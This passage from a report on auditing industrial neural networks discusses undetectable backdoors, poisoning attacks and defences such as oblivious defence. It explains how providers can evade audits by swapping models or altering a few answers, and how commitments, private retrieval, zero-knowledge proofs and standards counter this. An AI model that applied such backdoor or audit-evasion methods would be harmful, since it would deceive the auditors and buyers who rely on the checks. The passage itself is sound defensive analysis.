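These results are consistent with formal verification. If a sound verifier proves that a label stays the same throughout a domain, no backdoor can change it within that domain, at least in exact arithmetic. But a fast, sound verifier can never certify a backdoored network at a radius large enough to include the secret change. If it regularly certified honest networks at that radius, a tester could use it to tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. For the training methods in the full-access result, the verifier must therefore be inconclusive on nearly all honest networks too.

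A company that buys a network therefore can't rule out a backdoor by measuring accuracy, searching for failures or inspecting the weights. This doesn't mean that backdoors are common. To exploit one in the sorting camera, someone would need the key, a reason to let faulty parts through, and a way to make the precise change to the image. A dishonest parts supplier might have the reason, but a mark on the metal would still have to produce the right pixel values when photographed. A company that buys software to screen files for malware has more reason to worry, because an attacker controls every byte of the file.

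*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of some training examples. It proves that if training can then teach the network to recognise the secret trigger, a tester with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger in the same way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The result is most useful after an incident, because before one the tester usually has no examples of the trigger. It doesn't cover a supplier who chooses the random numbers used in training or edits the weights directly.

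Buyers can also try to prevent or disable backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- The buyer supplies the random numbers, and the supplier proves that it ran an agreed training program correctly. This takes the supplier much more work than training alone, and it is much harder to arrange when the buyer also relies on the supplier to design the training.
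- The buyer trains the network a little further. Some backdoors survive this.
- The buyer adds random noise to each input before the network sees it. The buyer has to know how large the secret change can be, and a supplier who knows about the noise can design around it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more promising reply. Its method removes backdoors by never relying on the network's answer to the input in question. Suppose a network should return exactly three times a sensor reading, and the reading is 5. A program can instead run the network on 7 and 2 and subtract the answers to get 21 − 6 = 15. If the program picks such pairs at random and combines many results, a false answer planted at 5 has no effect.

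The method requires the correct answers to closely follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. It could plausibly work for some sensor networks, although a company that knows the pattern may not need a neural network. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs of scratched metal, so the buyer's best protection there is to train the network in-house or choose a supplier with a good record and a lot to lose.

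### Whether the company answers honestly

A tester who gets answers from the company's server can't see what produced them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues write in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* that a provider might save computing power by using a smaller model than it promised, or might return random or human answers. A company may also switch networks after the test, either to cheat or in a routine update.

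Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that switches models but keeps the same answers for every input the auditor tried. The auditor wants to know the gap between two groups in how often they get a positive answer, such as the difference in acceptance rates between red and blue parts. This gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the company's type of model can fit any set of labels, the range of gaps still possible after the audit has a width of

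2 − (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of all possible inputs in each group that the auditor tried. With 10% of each group, the range is 1.8 wide, so the audit leaves almost everything open. The formula depends only on how many inputs the auditor tries in each group, so no clever choice of inputs can do better than a random one.

In experiments on three tabular datasets, the auditor tested models on 10% of the inputs. The most flexible models came close to the maximum range on two of the datasets, while linear models and simple neural networks left little room for a company to switch models on the two larger ones. The theorem describes a worst case, in which the company deliberately builds a second model around the audited answers. It doesn't weaken a random sample as evidence about the network that was tested, but that evidence doesn't apply to a replacement.

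A company can also keep its network and change the answers it sends. Suppose the sorting camera must label 360 of 400 photographs correctly and manages only 348. An employee could make it pass by correcting 12 labels before sending them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing 2 answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point between two equally large groups. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then removed the advertisements those searches would find.

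Testers can check for altered answers by including photographs that they have already seen the camera label in normal use. If the company changes 3% of its answers and can't recognise these checks, 20 checks have a 1 − 0.97^20 = 46% chance of exposing it, and 100 have a 95% chance. If the checks look different from the other photographs, the company can avoid altering its answers to them.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests comparing the company's answers with those of models an auditor could reasonably expect for the task. For the sorter, the tester could train several networks on similar photographs and be suspicious if the company's answers are much better than those of any of these networks. The paper also notes that manipulation is easier when the company sees all the queries before answering any, so the tester should send them one at a time.

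The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues goes further and hides which answers will count:

1. The two sides agree on a large set of inputs, say 2,000.
2. The company labels them all and makes a cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing the labels later.
3. The tester retrieves the labels of 400 randomly chosen inputs by *private information retrieval*, a method that doesn't reveal to the company which labels the tester read.

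The retrieval step took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte collection and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one, not counting preparation. In the simulations, the chance of detecting manipulation often roughly doubled, but it stayed very low when one group made up only 8% of the inputs, even with 50 checks.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for a company to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't prove that changing fewer would fail. A company could hide a one-point gap across the full set by changing 10 of 2,000 answers, or 0.5%, the same share as 2 of 400. It would then have at best an even chance of passing on a random 400, but each check would be no more likely to expose it than before. The protocol mainly works against a company that wants to be sure of passing. It also can't show that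 a network produced the labels, since people could have labelled all 2,000 photographs by hand.

### Proving which network answered

Cryptography can close part of this gap. The company commits to the weights that the tester examined, and later attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to an answer, which shows that those weights produced it without revealing them. Each answer needs its own proof. For VGG16, the large image classifier from the verification competition, Zhu and colleagues report that an existing scheme took 88.3 seconds to generate a proof and 59.3 milliseconds to check it.

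At 1,000 parts an hour, proving every decision would take 24.5 hours of computing for each hour of production, so random checks are more practical. If the company used another network for 2% of the parts, proofs for 150 randomly chosen parts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those parts, and would take about 3.7 hours to generate. The tester should choose the parts after the company has recorded its answers; otherwise, the company could use the approved network only for the chosen parts. Newer schemes may be faster, but no such proof shows that the photograph came from the camera or that the label was right.

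With *attested hardware*, a special chip signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded, using a key that the chip's owner can't read. This is more convincing than a statement from the company, but according to the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the equipment must be installed on site.

Zhu and colleagues propose a statistical check that uses the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. During training, an auditor measures how much these outputs reveal about the input and relates that measure to accuracy. Later, the auditor can estimate accuracy from new intermediate outputs without the correct labels, and can check whether successive layers still fit together. Computation grows with the square of the number of samples. The auditor must be involved from training onwards, and calibrates the relationship on data from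 the same source as the training data. A new lamp or supplier could therefore make the accuracy estimate unreliable when the customer needs it.

These methods would be excessive for most factories. A tester who visits at short notice, copies the weights from the machine and compares them with the audited file will detect most substitutions with little effort. The company could still swap the file after the visit, so the conclusion applies only to that day. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies, and auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

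### Parts that belong to someone else

A company can be completely open and still lack information the tester needs. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues asked for audits to cover external components and supply-chain dependencies, a requirement the researchers had not found listed separately in the literature.

Suppose the sorting camera sends each photograph to an online service that reads the product code, and then uses that product's settings. The tester finds that the network mislabels at most 3% of parts when the code is read correctly, and the provider promises to misread at most 1% of codes. The sorter as a whole then mislabels at most 4% of parts. If an update to the service raises misreadings to 10%, the limit rises to 13%, although nothing in the factory has changed.

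The tester can't test an update that doesn't exist yet, so the claim has to be conditional: "The sorter labels at least 96% of parts correctly as long as the service misreads no more than 1% of product codes." The factory can check this condition by sending the same 300 stored photographs to the service every day. A rise from 1% to 10% would increase the expected misreadings from 3 to 30, which the factory would notice immediately. The tester can also disconnect the service, delay its replies and substitute wrong codes to see how the sorter responds. A sorter that stops the belt when it gets no reply is safer than one that continues with the previous product's settings.

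Developers often start from a network that another organisation trained on public photographs, then adapt it to their own task. The tester can examine the final weights but may be unable to learn whether the first organisation trained on any of the test photographs. Testing with new photographs taken in the factory avoids this problem, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor inherited from the original network.

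Outside firms may also have labelled the training data. If the factory has scrapped the parts, nobody can check whether a faint line in a photograph was a scratch or a hair on the lens. If the factory kept a random sample of a few hundred parts, the tester could estimate how many labels are wrong.

### Errors and incentives on the tester's side

The company being tested usually pays the tester, so a tester who fails too many products may lose business. The company can also choose between testers. Suppose a sorter should fail, but each tester has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If the company quietly commissions three independent tests, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can publish only that result.

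Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on those companies. The best reply to the objection is that financial auditors work under similar pressure, and Casper and colleagues describe the independence rules and public oversight that constrain financial auditors in the United States. Testers of industrial networks could accept similar rules, but their customers would have to ask whether they have.

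The factory that buys the sorting camera could itself pay for the test. The tester's customer would then want to know about faults, but the tester might lose access to the weights, which the maker controls.

Honest testers can still disagree about the same network, as Croce and Hein's retests of published defences showed. Testers can also read the same results differently, for example when they decide whether 30 photographs of red parts are enough. A testing company can measure this by having two employees judge the same files independently. Suppose they agree on 42 of 50 files, or 84%, and each passes 80% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A common measure, *Cohen's kappa*, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

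(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A customer should worry about a kappa of 0.5, because it means the verdict depends a good deal on who reads the file. But a high kappa doesn't prove quality, since two people using the same faulty tool will agree on its mistakes.

Some mistakes come from the test set-up. If the test program reads the colour channels in the wrong order, blue parts appear red, and the tester may report failures that never occur in production. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in a report, with safeguards against undue influence on its conclusions. The company's engineers would probably recognise the swapped colours at once.

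The company has less reason to point out a mistake that makes its product look good. To measure how often the usual tests catch such mistakes, a tester can plant known faults in copies of the network and the data, and ask a colleague who doesn't know about them to run the tests. The faults might be wrong labels, duplicate photographs or a network that ignores red parts. If the colleague finds 17 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate for faults of this kind is between about 62% and 97%, at 95% confidence.

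## What standards, law and practitioners ask of an audit

No single authority defines what an audit of an industrial neural network should contain, so testers have to decide. Practitioners have opinions, ISO and IEC have written documents on methods, and EU law imposes duties on some systems without specifying how much robustness is enough.

### What practitioners said they want

Owotogbe and colleagues provide the most systematic list of requirements. They searched the research literature, kept 74 of 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements for an audit framework. These include stating what the claim excludes, checking the test data for errors, and recording what the auditor could inspect. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were 4 or 5.

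The researchers called a requirement "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. Of the 43 requirements, 41 qualified. Agreement was highest for audit tools that work with the customer's existing systems (88.3%), checks on data quality (87.5%) and written records of risks, evidence and conclusions (86.7%). The two that fell short were giving priority to the people most exposed to a failure (71.9%) and training the network to be more robust (73.4%).

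The cut-off exaggerates the difference. Ninety-four people agreed with the training requirement, and 97 agreed with independent review, which counts as strongly supported. Few respondents opposed the two weaker requirements, and about a fifth were neutral on each. Standardised metrics drew the most disagreement (10.9%), although 82.8% agreed with them.

The comments suggest that training did worse because the survey item could be read as asking the auditor to apply it. One respondent objected to "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and an auditor who retrained the sorting camera's network would later have to judge their own work. In the final wording, the auditor checks whether the developer's change helped. There is less in the comments to explain why respondents hesitated over priorities among stakeholders. One wanted to separate identifying those affected from ranking them, and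 another wanted conclusions to depend on evidence, regardless of who takes part.

Of the 586 usable comments, 394 led to changes in wording or scope. Respondents mainly objected to applying every requirement in every case. They warned against overburdening low-risk systems, prescribing identical tools for different settings, and repeating an audit after every minor change. Some considered dashboards optional and said a company does not need a mature automated release process before it can be audited. Two comments led to the added requirement on external components. Nobody has rated this requirement because it was added after the survey.

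The survey measured whether the requirements seemed relevant to respondents. Nobody has yet tested them in real audits, so it is unknown whether an auditor who follows the list finds more faults. Respondents also did not have to choose between requirements, which made it easier to agree with each one. Of the 128 respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied at all. Deloitte, a professional services firm that could sell such audits, helped to fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

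Owotogbe and colleagues propose that several auditors assess the same system with and without the list. Planting known faults in the system, as in the previous section, would make the trial more informative. Until someone runs the trial, a customer can use the list to check a contract for omissions, but not as evidence that the resulting audit will be good.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The series has three parts, and only one is a finished international standard.

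| Part | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24029-1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Technical report | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods | International standard | Published August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft standard | Vote finished April 2026, still under development in June |

Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), sets out a workflow: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. If the system misses its objectives, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. This is sensible during development, but in an audit it could turn a failure into a pass unless the report also gives the original result, as in the Confiance.ai procedure.

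Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. The standard requires clearly defined attributes for the domain, but sets no general minimum for the size of the domain or the share of photographs for which the proof must succeed. Two testers could both follow the standard correctly even if one proved that the machine with two sensor voltages accepts the good part when each voltage drifts by 0.1, and the other proved it for a drift of 0.7.

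"Tested according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" is therefore an incomplete claim. A sample screen in Numalis' slides shows a "delta max" of 0.00225 for one data point, presumably the largest disturbance for which the tool could prove stability. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The screen is only a demonstration, but a customer who saw the standard's name without this number could easily expect much more robustness.

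Part 3 is still a draft, which BSI, the British standards body, released for comment in February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). It would have testers choose thresholds based on the task, domain, use and existing good practice. A company that set no threshold at the start of a project would have to set one during design, taking account of baseline performance. A developer could then set the threshold just below what the network already achieves.

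Under the draft, the company would also regularly collect data from actual use after installation and test the network against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. Two families of methods would serve only to compare networks. One measures how well the data separate into classes, and the other measures how sharply the network's output space curves. A good score on either would not show that a network is robust enough.

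### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold. Systems must also perform consistently throughout their life, and the maker must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the maker can address with backups or fail-safe plans. Where relevant, the maker must also protect them against attacks such as manipulated training data and adversarial examples. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a maker that breaches these duties may face a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

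An industrial system is high-risk if the network is, or is a safety component of, a product that requires an outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act. These include laws on lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, for example if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or if it allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or evaluates their performance.

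The sorting camera would normally be neither, since a missed scratch on a painted part endangers nobody. This could change if the factory also used it to evaluate workers on how fast they load the belt. The high-risk rules usually don't cover a network that predicts when a milling machine needs new bearings either, but they may well cover one that keeps the pressure in a gas grid within safe limits.

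| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, except biometrics | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance | The maker may do so if it has fully applied the relevant European standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of the product | Whoever the product law prescribes, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

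A 2026 amendment set these dates, postponing the original ones of August 2026 and August 2027. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design later changes significantly.

The outside body must be a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A testing company without this status can only supply evidence for the maker's technical file. A maker that is allowed to assess itself can still choose to hire a tester. For a water company buying a control system, the tester's work may be the only independent check before installation.

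Some product laws let makers avoid an outside assessment by applying European standards for the product. Under the AI Act, a maker may do this only if it has also applied European standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A maker may therefore need an outside assessment if there is no standard on robustness.

### The European standards that fill in the details

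When the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request for such standards.

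The Commission announced the first citation of a harmonised standard for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a page from the draft stage, describes requirements for the set of procedures a provider uses to meet its duties throughout an AI system's life. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore expect authorities to presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its network is robust.

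Work on robustness is further behind, and the public listings conflict. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the second part of the planned standard EN 18229 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also lists this part as transparency. A DIN page for a fourth part, on accuracy alone, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026. The committee has probably divided the original topic, but none of these listings shows clearly which part now covers robustness. The part on logging is further along, and its draft went to national members for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

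The new standards are linked to the ISO/IEC series. JTC 21, the European committee writing them, collaborated on the part about formal methods, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European adoption of the overview. Numalis goes further in its slides, stating that the European framework refers to the series for robustness and that its own tool, Saimple, ensures compliance. The wording of the final standard will determine whether any reference to the series is binding or only suggests further reading. Even a binding reference would not set a pass mark, because the formal-methods part has none.

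A standard can decide who needs an outside assessment, so it matters who writes it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in how the responsible organisations develop EU AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies that sell testing tools have useful expertise, but they also gain if the standard favours their method. Outsiders can judge such influence only if they can see who proposed each part of the standard.

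### Aviation, machinery and California

Aviation rules are stricter about approval and set more specific limits on dangerous failures. An authority must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service, and the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably cause a crash with many deaths should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to support that claim from tests alone.

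Aviation authorities therefore require a more rigorous software development process as the consequences of an error become worse, rather than a measured failure rate. This works for conventional programs because an engineer can trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can do the same for each weight in a trained network. In their work on the bearing estimator, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried to find other evidence that could serve the same purpose.

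A new EU regulation on machines is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand is a safety component, but if its weights stay fixed after training, it is open to dispute whether its behaviour is "self-evolving". The maker should therefore ask a notified body early. The AI Act of 2024 also covered such machines, but legislators negotiating its 2026 amendment discussed leaving them to machinery law, so a maker should check the amended text before planning two sets of tests.

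AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed making AI auditors enrol in a public register before they carry out audits required by state law, and giving people a way to report misconduct. A factory could use such a register to check whether a tester has a record of complaints. Enrolment alone would be weak evidence that the tester can find a fault in a sorting camera, and it would provide no information about a particular product.

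### What a certificate covers

A certificate can cover a company's procedures, the development of one system, the finished product, or a person. The following table shows what each type would cover for the sorting camera.

| What the certificate covers | What the certifier examines | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Responsibilities, procedures and records across the company | Whether the staff followed the procedures for this camera, and how well it works |
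| Development process | How the company designs, tests and maintains AI functions | How often the camera makes mistakes |
| Product | Test results for a stated version | How other versions perform, or this one outside the tested domain |
| Person | Knowledge and skills | Anything about the camera |

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, belong in the first row. LNE's process certificate, described in the first section, belongs in the second. Numalis also offers certification of people's AI competence. These all have some value, because a company with good records can trace a missed defect to the network version that caused it. But a supplier could truthfully advertise any of them alongside the camera, and a hurried buyer might assume that someone had tested the camera.

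A useful product certificate for the sorting camera might state: "Network version 3.2, on camera model B with software build 118, labels at least 90% of parts of each colour correctly, at 95% confidence. This result applies to painted parts 5 to 30 cm long, with the lamp at 80% to 100% of normal brightness. The network was tested in March 2027. This certificate is not valid after retraining or a change of camera." Without the version, the supplier could install a newer network that nobody had tested. Without the domain, the buyer might use the camera on unpainted parts, and without the criterion, the buyer would not know how accurate the network had to be to pass.

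These details are needed even when a certificate has an expiry date. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for systems that are high-risk because of the product and up to four years for other high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A maker that retrained its network every month would produce 60 versions in five years. The buyer should ask which versions the certificate covers and who decides whether retraining is a substantial modification.

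### Common thresholds or thresholds set by use

Buyers have good reasons to want common thresholds, since a small factory may have nobody who can judge whether 90% accuracy under a dimmed lamp is adequate. If each supplier sets its own threshold, a camera with 90% accuracy can pass while one with 95% fails, and the supplier with the lower standard can advertise the pass. A common threshold would also reduce the pressure on testers, who could no longer attract customers by accepting weaker results. Regulators could more easily treat similar companies alike.

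The same mistake can have very different consequences. Suppose a factory makes a million parts a year, 1% of them are faulty, and the network misses 2% of the faulty ones. Then 200 faulty parts reach customers. If each is a scratched bracket that costs €5 to replace, the annual loss is €1,000. If each is a cracked brake part that causes €50,000 of damage on average, the loss is €10 million, apart from any injuries. The brake parts would therefore need a much lower threshold than the 2% that would be reasonable for the brackets.

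A common threshold also sets different standards if the test photographs differ in difficulty. A network that labels 95% of clear photographs correctly may be worse than one that labels 90% of dim and blurred ones correctly. To apply the same standard to brackets, solder joints and bread, testers would need equally difficult photographs of each. A shared public test set would solve this for a single type of product, but suppliers could then adapt their networks to it, as developers can with AutoAttack.

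Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards and certification bodies to set common requirements for how companies support robustness claims, rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold. These requirements would cover terms, minimum evidence, the auditor's access and competence, and when to reassess. Thresholds would depend on the use, and the company would have to justify them. This approach fits the evidence better than a universal threshold, but a justification can be weak, and a company that writes its own has little reason to be strict.

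The machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1 offers a way to limit that freedom. A designer estimates how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. These estimates determine which of five reliability levels the safety function must meet. The threshold depends on the use, but designers who make the same estimates get the same level.

Industry bodies could do something similar for inspection networks, with one class for cosmetic defects, another for defects that stop a product working and a third for defects that could injure someone. Each class would have a maximum rate of missed defects. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a network meets a 5% limit for cosmetic defects would take about 60 faulty parts with no misses, and a 0.1% limit for dangerous defects would take about 3,000. The supplier could still dispute which class applies, but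 the class would determine the threshold.
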